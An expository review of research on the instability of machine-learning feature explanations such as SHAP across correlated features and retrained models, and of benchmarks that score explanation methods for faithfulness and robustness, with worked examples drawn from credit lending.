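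SHAP attributions can depend entirely on which of two correlated features a model splits on. Suppose a model has a single split that adds 0.10 to the predicted risk of people who earn less than 40 and subtracts 0.10 for everyone else. A second model instead adds 0.10 for people with a debt ratio above 0.35 and subtracts 0.10 for everyone else. If both rules put 90% of applicants on the same side, the two models make identical predictions for those applicants and may be equally accurate. But SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to income and the second's entirely to the debt ratio, because a feature that a model never uses has an attribution of zero.

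Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the model's first choice between the two features influences which ends up more important, even when hundreds of trees give the other more chances to be chosen. A split on income removes some of the error that income could explain and, because the two features overlap, some that the debt ratio could explain. They suggest that income keeps a slight advantage in explaining the remaining error, and that later trees compound it. In a test with five equally important features correlated at 0.9, the leading feature's share of the importance grew steadily as they added trees to one model, but stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

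The growth is real, but a simple calculation casts doubt on the cause. If the target is the sum of two standardized features with a correlation of 0.8, each feature has a covariance of 1.8 with the target. A first step that fits a line to one feature at a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts 0.18 times that feature from the target. That feature's covariance with the remaining error falls to 1.62, but the other feature's falls only to 1.656, so in this linear version the next step picks the other feature, offsetting the first choice.

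The lasting lead may come instead from chance patterns in the training records, which a model fits more closely as it adds trees. In linear regression, the variance of the estimated gap between the two features' coefficients is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features, so at ρ = 0.9 it is ten times as large as for uncorrelated features.

### The impossibility theorem

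The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of ambiguity the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best. Caraker and colleagues asked whether one ranking of features could hold for all of them. They write φⱼ(f) for the global importance of feature j in model f, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and define three properties of a ranking:

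- It is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

Here, a ranking is "faithful" if it matches the model's SHAP importances, whether or not those importances describe the model well. This is narrower than the term's meaning elsewhere in the literature.

A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, it contains a model f in which the first is more important and a model f′ in which the second is. The theorem is that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for f′, in which the debt ratio is more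 important. But to be faithful to f′, it must rank the debt ratio above income, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their estimates of how lopsided the credit becomes also depend on axioms about boosting, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The Lean check guarantees that the estimates follow from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies those axioms. It also revealed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

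The theorem is simple, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, because a fixed ranking cannot match two rankings that disagree. Read literally, their definitions make the theorem true without completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking income first and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking the debt ratio first, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. A tie also fails, because the definition requires an order whenever the importances differ. Completeness matters only if "faithful" means that the ranking never contradicts the model's order. Tying the two features then avoids the conflict, and Caraker and colleagues recommend doing so.

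The Rashomon property only requires that a reversed model exist, even if training would produce it once in a million attempts, so it doesn't establish how often models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, each will rank higher half the time. Income and debt ratio are not interchangeable, and reversals were much rarer in the credit data. In simulated data where the two had a correlation of 0.99, only 8% of 25 models reversed their usual order. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but none was unstable. Age and length of credit history, for example, were strongly correlated, but age was about three times as important.

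### How lopsided the credit becomes

Once a model has used income, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance of the debt ratio is new information. From this, Caraker and colleagues assume that out of T trees, T/(2 − ρ²) split on the feature that came first and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) on the other. With 100 trees and ρ = 0.8, that is about 74 and 26. The ratio of the two features' importance is then

1/(1 − ρ²)

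which is 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9.

These figures are too high, because a tree with one split can only separate high incomes from low ones. If income follows a normal distribution, replacing each value with the average of its half keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), with α about 2/π. The value that best fitted their experiments was 0.60. They counted splits in models with groups of five correlated features:

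| ρ | Original formula | Corrected (α = 2/π) | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.69 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The correction works for one-split trees with strongly correlated features. For deeper trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so the formula doesn't predict the ratio well. Converting splits to SHAP values adds more error, because the axioms treat the SHAP importance per split as constant, when its standard deviation was about 35% of its mean for one-split trees and 66% at depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe their bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which may be generous.

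### How common reversals are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, using the boosting program XGBoost with different seeds. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%.

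One pair of minor features is enough to meet the criterion, so the survey doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Datasets with many features also have many pairs that could qualify. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

Twenty models are too few to measure a 10% rate well. If exactly 10% of all possible retrained models reverse a pair, the chance of seeing at least three reversals is only 32%. The paper also gives the survey's power as 60%, but that figure applies to a true rate of 15%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a lower bound and that the real share is probably 75 to 85%. But the real share could also be lower than 68%, because a pair with a true rate of 5% still meets the criterion 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 50 such pairs would count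 as unstable 98% of the time if the pairs were independent.

Some of the instability in their other tests came from changing the data. On the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of tumour cells, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable when each seed also changed how the data was split into training and test sets. The number fell to 102 when only the training seed changed. Neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs across 20 retrained networks. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP explains little of this, since rerunning it on one fixed network made only 47 pairs unstable.

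A change in the main reason for refusal matters more to the applicant. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. This figure appears to include anyone for whom even one of the 25 models disagreed, so the chance that a single retraining would change the reason is probably much lower.

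### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which does not change the model the lender uses. In its simplest form, DASH trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. If the gap between two features' importances has a standard deviation of σ across models, the average gap has a standard deviation of σ/√M.

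The fuller version in *First-Mover Bias* trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10 to 50% of the features, so different models rely on different features from a correlated group. DASH then discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values.

Most of the benefit comes from training the models independently. With simulated features correlated at 0.9, the full procedure and plain reseeding both scored about 0.98 for agreement between repeated rankings. The best single model scored 0.958, and a single model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. On the breast cancer data, the scores were 0.376 for a single model, 0.862 for reseeding and 0.925 for the full procedure.

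Changing the seed produces different models only if training has a random step. When Caraker and colleagues let XGBoost use every row and every feature for each tree, which is its default, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The short sample program in their paper changes only the seed, so it would train 25 copies of the same model and find perfect agreement.

An average almost never produces an exact tie, so DASH also needs a rule for declaring one. For each pair of features, Caraker and colleagues compute

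Z = |D̄| / (σ̂/√M)

where D̄ is the average difference in importance over M models and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the difference. If Z is below 1.96, they report a tie. Suppose that in five models the importance of income minus that of the debt ratio is 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.02. The average is 0.012 and the standard deviation 0.0259, so Z is 1.04 and the features tie.

The same numbers give the number of models needed to settle the order. For the average to be in the wrong order at most 5% of the time, M must be at least

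2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true gap. If Δ = 0.012 and σ = 0.0259, the answer is 13 models. A single model would have the wrong order about 32% of the time. Five models give only a rough estimate of the gap, however. Its 95% confidence interval here runs from −0.020 to 0.044, and if the true gap is zero, no number of models will settle the order.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than Caraker and colleagues suggest. They treat a pair with Z of at least 1.96 as having a reversal rate of about 2.5% or less, but that figure is the chance that the average is in the wrong order. Single models can reverse the pair far more often. With M = 25, a pair that just passes has a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, and about 35% of single models would reverse it. With only five models, the threshold is also too low, because two equally important features would pass about 12% of the time instead of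 5%.

Some pairs need many more than 25 models. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. Averages of 25 models reversed the pair 29.8% of the time. For averages of 50, the formula predicts a reversal rate of 14%. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models, so every average probably used the same ones.

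### Whether an average explains the model that decided

A refused applicant wants to know why the lender's model refused them, and the lender normally uses one model, not 25. Suppose it uses the one-split model above that looks only at income. An explanation averaged over models trained with many seeds might attribute the refusal half to income and half to the debt ratio. The applicant might then pay off some debts, which could not change this model's output.

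Caraker and colleagues accept part of this objection. They distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a type of model tends to learn, and they intend DASH for the second. They note that a single fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and for debugging it they recommend its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. But they also recommend DASH for refusal notices, and would tell an applicant that income and debt ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons in a notice to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A notice that cites a feature the model ignored would therefore be hard to defend, even if the explanation stayed the same across retrained models.

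The same confusion affects Caraker and colleagues' claim about discrimination audits. They argue that if postcode, a possible stand-in for race, is correlated with income and about equally important, an audit based on SHAP is a coin flip. This is true of two audits of separately trained models. But two auditors who apply an exact explainer to the same deployed model, with the same background data, will get the same answer. They cannot tell from that one model whether their finding will hold after the next retraining.

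For other purposes, the right explanation is an average over models trained with different random seeds. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer has no reason to care about the model from one particular seed. An applicant who plans to reapply after the lender retrains its model may also learn more from the average, since nobody yet knows which feature the next model will weight most heavily.

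A lender could avoid the conflict by making its decisions with the average of all 25 models. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's output, the average of the 25 models' SHAP values is exactly the SHAP explanation of the combined model, if all 25 explanations use the same output scale and background data. The lender would have to average the signed values for each applicant, because a global average of absolute values loses the direction of each effect. It would also have to run and validate 25 models instead of one. Caraker and colleagues present DASH only as a way to explain models and do not test this option.

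### Which credit features keep their rank

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan to train 100 XGBoost models with different seeds to predict who would miss the next payment. The models were about equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by global SHAP importance.

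They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models and n the number of features. S is the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.977 between two models. But this average hides large differences between features:

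| Feature | Position in the 100 rankings |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two-month payment delay in September | 2nd in 93, 1st or 3rd in 7 |
| September bill | 3rd to 5th |
| Payment made in August | 4th to 9th |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight-month payment delay in April | 79th in all 100 |

Lin and Wang conclude that the strongest and weakest features keep their ranks while those in the middle move. The stability of the weakest features means little, because some of them almost never occur. Only two of the 30,000 customers had an eight-month delay in April, so the models could learn almost nothing from that feature. Such features still raise W, which counts all 79 features equally.

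The study covers one dataset and one type of model, and Lin and Wang did not test whether correlation caused the movement. Correlation is a plausible cause for the revolving credit features, since customers who carry a balance one month often do so the next. Caraker and colleagues found in the same dataset that the order of two consecutive monthly bills, correlated at 0.95, still reversed 16% of the time after they averaged 25 models.

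The two studies are consistent if reversals depend on the gap between two features (Δ) relative to its standard deviation across seeds (σ). If the gap varies normally, a single model reverses the pair with probability Φ(−Δ/σ). Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps, it predicted reversals in 40% of models on average, but the actual rate was 18%. All 228 pairs with gaps above 1.96 standard deviations had reversal rates below 5%. Caraker and colleagues estimated the gaps and the reversals from the same models, so the comparison mainly checks the shape of the distribution and does not test predictions for new models.

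### Signal and noise in text classifiers

Retraining also changes which words explain a language model's classification. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They compared only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only articles that all those models classified the same way. They explained the classifications with layer-wise relevance propagation, which has no random step and passes the output score back through the network to give each word a share. They argue that when equally good models give different explanations, presenting only one is arbitrary. A simpler model based on hand-designed features of the text gave the same explanation after every retraining, but was slightly less accurate.

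Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, tested a way to put numbers on this variation. Let a(s, w) be the relevance of word w in the model with seed s. The signal S is the variance, across words, of each word's average relevance. The noise N is the variance of a word's relevance across seeds, averaged over all the words. Their ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio:

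SNR = S/N

Unlike Δ/σ, which concerns one pair of features, this ratio describes a whole text. It can miss serious disagreement, as an example with two models and four words shows:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First case, model 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second case, model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second case, model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

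In both cases the average relevances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the signal and the noise are both 0.01, and the SNR is 1. But the correlation between the two models' explanations is 1 in the first case, where they rank the words in the same order, and 0 in the second.

Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend correlating each model's explanation with the average of the others. Correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every word's relevance, so they also plot the range of each word's relevance. They trained 200 models with different random seeds and kept 100 that were equally accurate. When they trained only the final classification layer, the top seven words of a 51-word text came from the same ten words in all 100 models. When they trained the whole network, most of the 51 words appeared in at least one model's top seven.

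*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) used the correlation measure to find out when explanations stay the same. In its easiest task, the two classes of sentences differed only in that one always contained "John" and the other "James". The explanations were almost identical across 100 models and gave high relevance only to the name. When a random word replaced "James", the models could recognize the second class only by the absence of "John". The average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, because the explainer can give relevance only to words in the text.

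On realistic tasks, explanations were apparently more stable when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than when they distinguished news from opinion (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts also differed in length and language.

"John" and the credit limit remain the top features because no other feature would work nearly as well in their place. When several features can substitute for one another, as with consecutive monthly bills or the many small signs of an opinion piece, the seed has more influence over which of them appear in the explanation.

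## Benchmarks that rank explanation methods for faithfulness and robustness

Because a stable explanation can still be wrong, benchmarks usually report both a faithfulness score and a score for input stability, called robustness. Faithfulness tests change the input and check whether the model's output responds as the explanation implies. The many versions of this test often rank the same explainers differently.

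### Tests that need no right answer

The simplest tests remove features. Suppose an explanation of a negative film review picks out a set of words, R. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to "negative" for the whole review x. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If a model's probability for its predicted class is 0.95 on a whole review, 0.40 without the words the explanation selected, and 0.90 with only those words, then comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. This interpretation is valid only if the output changes because information was removed. But a review without its key words is unlike the training data, so part of the change may occur because the text is unnatural.

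Deletion and insertion tests do the same thing step by step for heatmaps. Deletion sets pixels to zero, from highest attribution to lowest, and if the heatmap is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Zeroing and blurring are different ways to represent a missing pixel, and the choice affects the result, as the choice of baseline does for Integrated Gradients.

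Other tests also use the sizes of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation, the kind of test that Kiourti and colleagues used, correlates the summed attributions of random features with the fall in the output when baseline values replace them. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, compares the two amounts directly:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input. The sum is the drop in the model's output that the attributions predict, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Computing infidelity does not require removing features. The evaluator chooses how I varies, from slight noise to full replacement by a baseline. This choice assumes that the explanation was meant to describe changes of that kind.

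The formula also treats each attribution as a rate of change. For the model f(x) = 2x at x = 3, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 and the SHAP value is 6. If x falls by 1, the output falls by 2, which matches the gradient. Unless the SHAP value is first converted to a rate, the formula uses it to predict a fall of 6, giving a squared error of 16 even though both attributions describe the model correctly.

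### Three explanations and three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which three of these tests each favour a different explanation. The model has four features, here A, B, C and D, which are either present or absent. The values that matter are:

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
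| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |

The next table gives scores for three explanations of the case where all four features are present. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
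|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In this example, infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time. Removing A lowers the score from 20 to 8, a fall of 12, and removing B, C or D lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The AB explanation gives these numbers, so its infidelity is zero. The BC explanation is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the average squared error, is 102/4 = 25.5.

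Sufficiency keeps only the top two features. A and B alone score 1, 19 short of the full score, while B and C alone score 7, so the BC explanation ranks first. Comprehensiveness removes the top two features. Removing C and D leaves a score of 1, the largest drop of the three, so the CD explanation ranks first. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in opposite orders.

The three scores disagree because C and D interact. Removing C alone causes a drop of 2 and removing D alone causes a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19, because A and B contribute almost nothing without at least one of C and D. A test that removes one feature at a time can't detect this interaction. None of the three scores contains a mistake, and even perfect estimates of them would give three different winners.

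### How much metrics disagree in practice

The four-feature model shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Measuring that requires running many metrics on many explainers. Two earlier toolkits, OpenXAI and Quantus, made this easier by collecting metrics in one place. OpenXAI, for example, adds noise to the top-ranked features and then to the remaining ones, and compares how far the prediction moves each time. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) criticizes OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data and describes Quantus as a tool for image classifiers.

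In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 earlier comparisons of explainers and found that they covered few methods and sometimes contradicted one another, for instance about Grad-CAM. Their own benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 explainers on 20 metrics. Eleven of these measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity, which is how widely an explanation spreads its attributions. LATEC covers images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent an object), with three datasets and three model designs for each. Some explainers work only with some models, which leaves 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, dataset and model. Each combination is scored on 50 inputs, for a total of 378,000 scores.

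Because the metrics use different scales, Klein and colleagues compare ranks. For each metric, they take an explainer's median score on each combination of dataset and model, then rank the explainers by the average of these medians. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each explainer's ranks across metrics of the same type. The standard deviation is important because the mean can hide disagreement between metrics. On images, Integrated Gradients had a mean rank of 8.3 for robustness, but it came first on two robustness metrics and between 11th and 13th on the other four.

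They also tested whether an explainer's ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would. On images, the ranks of Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP variants varied less than random ranks in a large majority of cases. For four other explainers, the ranks did so in only about 27% of cases. The ranks in the remaining 73% may still not be random, because six or eleven ranks are too few for a powerful test.

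The published ranks also let us compare the two types of metric. The table gives the standard deviation of each explainer's ranks, averaged over all explainers, and the value expected from the same number of random ranks.

| Data | Faithfulness metrics | Random | Robustness metrics | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 explainers) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Point clouds (14 explainers) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

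On point clouds, the faithfulness metrics disagreed with each other almost as much as random rankings would, while the robustness metrics agreed clearly more. On images, the two types agreed to a similar degree. Some of the agreement on robustness arises because three of the six metrics (RIS, RRS and ROS) are near-duplicates that share a numerator. On images, these three never placed an explainer more than one rank apart.

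The table leaves out the medical scans because three of the faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 explainers identically there, largely in the order the paper lists them. That looks more like the result of tied scores than agreement among the metrics.

### Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations

Some of this disagreement may come from metrics that don't work. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a new test and use damaged explanations to compare it with older tests. They reason that an accurate description of how a model uses its features should make it possible to predict the model's output on new data.

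One benchmark plots an explainer's attributions for each feature against the feature's values in the training records. It then averages the attributions within 20 bands of values to get a curve for each feature. To predict the output for a new record, it reads each feature's contribution off that feature's curve and adds the contributions to a constant. The score is the R² of these predictions against the model's outputs, on records held back from the explainer. The method has no other adjustable parts, so fitting can't make up for a poor explanation.

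Selbæk and Hammer tested SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE). A PDP sets one feature to the same value in every record and shows the model's average output at each value. ALE is a variant that makes only small changes to each record. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for PDP and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat, and rescaling them with a regression raises its average R² to 0.76.

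The test scores a summary of many local explanations rather than the list that one applicant receives. For the model f = x₁ · x₂, with independent features that average zero, the exact SHAP values are x₁x₂/2 for each feature. At any given value of one feature, these average to zero over the values of the other, so both curves are flat. R² is therefore zero even though every local explanation is correct, because a sum of separate curves can't express an interaction.

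To test the metrics, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling the values along each curve. They then counted how often a metric gave the intact explanation the better score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

| Metric | Mild noise | Shuffled curves | Average of all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
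| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity (robustness) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The new test did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the difference was not significant. The damaged explanation usually scored better on sparseness and complexity. Both measure how concentrated the attributions are, and noise can concentrate them by randomly inflating one feature's attribution. A benchmark that averages these scores with faithfulness would reward some kinds of damage.

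Infidelity did well when noise made the attributions larger but failed when shuffling left their sizes unchanged. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the metric mostly tests magnitude. This may be partly because SHAP values are amounts, while the infidelity formula expects rates. For a nearly linear model, using amounts makes the score depend heavily on their size and hardly at all on whether they belong to the right feature values.

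Max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change in an explanation under small input changes, did well because noise and shuffling make a curve jagged, so the attributions jump between neighbouring values. This has little to do with faithfulness, since a smooth curve with the wrong sign would pass. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the damage also suits the new test, which makes its predictions from the curves they damaged.

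### When faithfulness metrics agree

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among metrics than LATEC had. They applied 13 explainers and 17 metrics to four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. Five faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and a step-by-step deletion test, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a test called monotonicity correlated with none of them. Infidelity gave nearly all the explainers the same score, and monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was usually 0. Saifullah and colleagues recommend against using either in this setting.

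For words, positions and image patches, they tried several replacement values and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the input being unlike the training data. This is sensible, but a replacement that leaves some of the information in place would also reduce accuracy only slightly.

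But the metrics that agree all replace the same groups of features with the same values and record the change in the output. These shared replacements may explain much of the agreement. Occlusion, which ranked best for faithfulness, computes its attributions in almost the same way, by covering a few words or patches at a time with those values. Its top ranking is therefore partly due to its similarity to the tests.

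The three explainers that did best across all the criteria gave conflicting explanations. For one document classifier, raw attention, which takes importance directly from a transformer's attention weights, placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while Integrated Gradients placed most of them in the text. Someone deciding which of the two inputs to improve would reach opposite conclusions depending on which explainer they used.

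### Whether a rank carries over to other data

Within one kind of data, a ranking may carry over fairly well. Klein and colleagues found that rankings differed only slightly between ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and satellite images. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM, its relatives and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose ranks changed with the model's design. They did not retrain any model with another seed, so the ranks don't include that source of variation.

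Changing the kind of data mattered much more. LIME's average faithfulness rank was the worst of 17 explainers on images and the best of 14 on point clouds. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, was among the best for faithfulness and robustness on images, but on point clouds its average ranks were 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness, in the middle of the field. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice because they consider it consistently among the best on both criteria.

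For tabular data, Selbæk and Hammer found that dependence between features predicts whether SHAP or PDP ranks higher. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible summary of a model by separate curves. Accordingly, SHAP scored slightly below PDP on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. SHAP scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another, and led by 0.096 on average. A ranking from a dataset without strongly correlated features may therefore not hold for a lender whose data has them.

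Small differences in rank may not carry over to other datasets. Saifullah and colleagues found that many differences between explainers were not statistically significant, even across all their datasets and models. On some metrics, hardly any were significant.

### Whether robust explainers are also faithful

In LATEC's average ranks, the rank correlation between faithfulness and robustness is a little under 0.5 on images and about −0.7 on point clouds. Much of the correlation on images comes from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which did badly on both, and without them it is only about 0.2. On point clouds, LIME came first for faithfulness and last for robustness, while an attention-based explainer came first for robustness and second to last for faithfulness.

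Even the negative result depends on the choice of metrics. On point clouds, raw attention ranked first among the 14 explainers on infidelity and last on deletion. Selbæk and Hammer found no clear relationship between max-sensitivity and their own faithfulness score. The average correlation was 0.035 when they ranked the four explainers separately for each model and dataset.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* treats stability as a quality to measure in its own right. Its Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

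ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

where Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. Four axioms say when an explanation should stay nearly the same:

- The input changes slightly.
- Someone merges two features that carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.
- Further training or retraining changes the model slightly.
- The distribution of the data shifts slightly.

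A separate version for time series compares consecutive moments. The accompanying benchmark, ERI-Bench, uses brain recordings, movement data, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10 images.

The formula for merged features penalizes a reasonable explanation. It drops the duplicate's attribution and compares the rest with the explanation after merging. If SHAP gives 0.3 to each of the two temperature features and 0.6 to the merged feature, the formula compares 0.3 with 0.6 and counts the difference as drift. Adding the two attributions first would show that the explanation hasn't changed.

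The results also need to be interpreted cautiously, because random attributions drifted less over time than SHAP or Integrated Gradients on all three time-series datasets. One of the published drift values is negative, which is impossible for a distance. MCIR, an explainer that accounts for dependence between features, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect scores are not an experimental finding.

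The most useful experiment compares stability with how well the explanations support a separate prediction task. The constant explanation had a perfect ERI but an R² of about zero. An explainer that multiplies each input by its gradient had an ERI of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87, the highest of the four explanations tested. The paper concludes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The claim that it is necessary is hard to reconcile with these results, because the least stable explanation was the most useful.

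### Choosing a test

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that metrics can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different properties. On this view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of features alone doesn't make that claim clear. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those features, that they would be enough to produce it, or that the output would change by certain amounts without them. The choice of test should therefore depend on how people will use the explanation.

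This defence works well for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it is much weaker for a metric that scores shuffled explanations better than intact ones or gives almost every explainer the same score. Before relying on a metric, a user can shuffle some explanations and check that their scores get worse.

The paper's main case is a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in a loan refusal. The method uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the possible reasons. For example, a short credit history and high credit use might together add 4 to the log odds of default, though neither adds anything alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two reasons then get Shapley values of 2 each, and the others get 3 and 2.5, so a notice with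 two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the credit use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The two removal tests also rank different notices first here. The missed payment and the inquiries alone produce 5.5 of the full 9.5 points, more than any other pair, so they do best on sufficiency. Removing the missed payment and the high credit use lowers the score by 7, more than removing the Wells Fargo pair does, so that notice does better on comprehensiveness. Replacing the short credit history instead of the high credit use would give the same result.

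An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the comprehensiveness test, while an auditor who wants to know whether the stated reasons could account for most of the score needs the sufficiency test. Testing one reason at a time can also mislead the applicant. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so each factor appears harmless when tested alone.

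A lender should therefore decide what to claim in its notice before it compares explainers. It can then run the test that matches that claim on its own model and applicants, replacing the removed features with values from the comparison group named in the notice. It should report faithfulness and robustness as separate scores, since averaging them could hide that an explainer is very stable but wrong.

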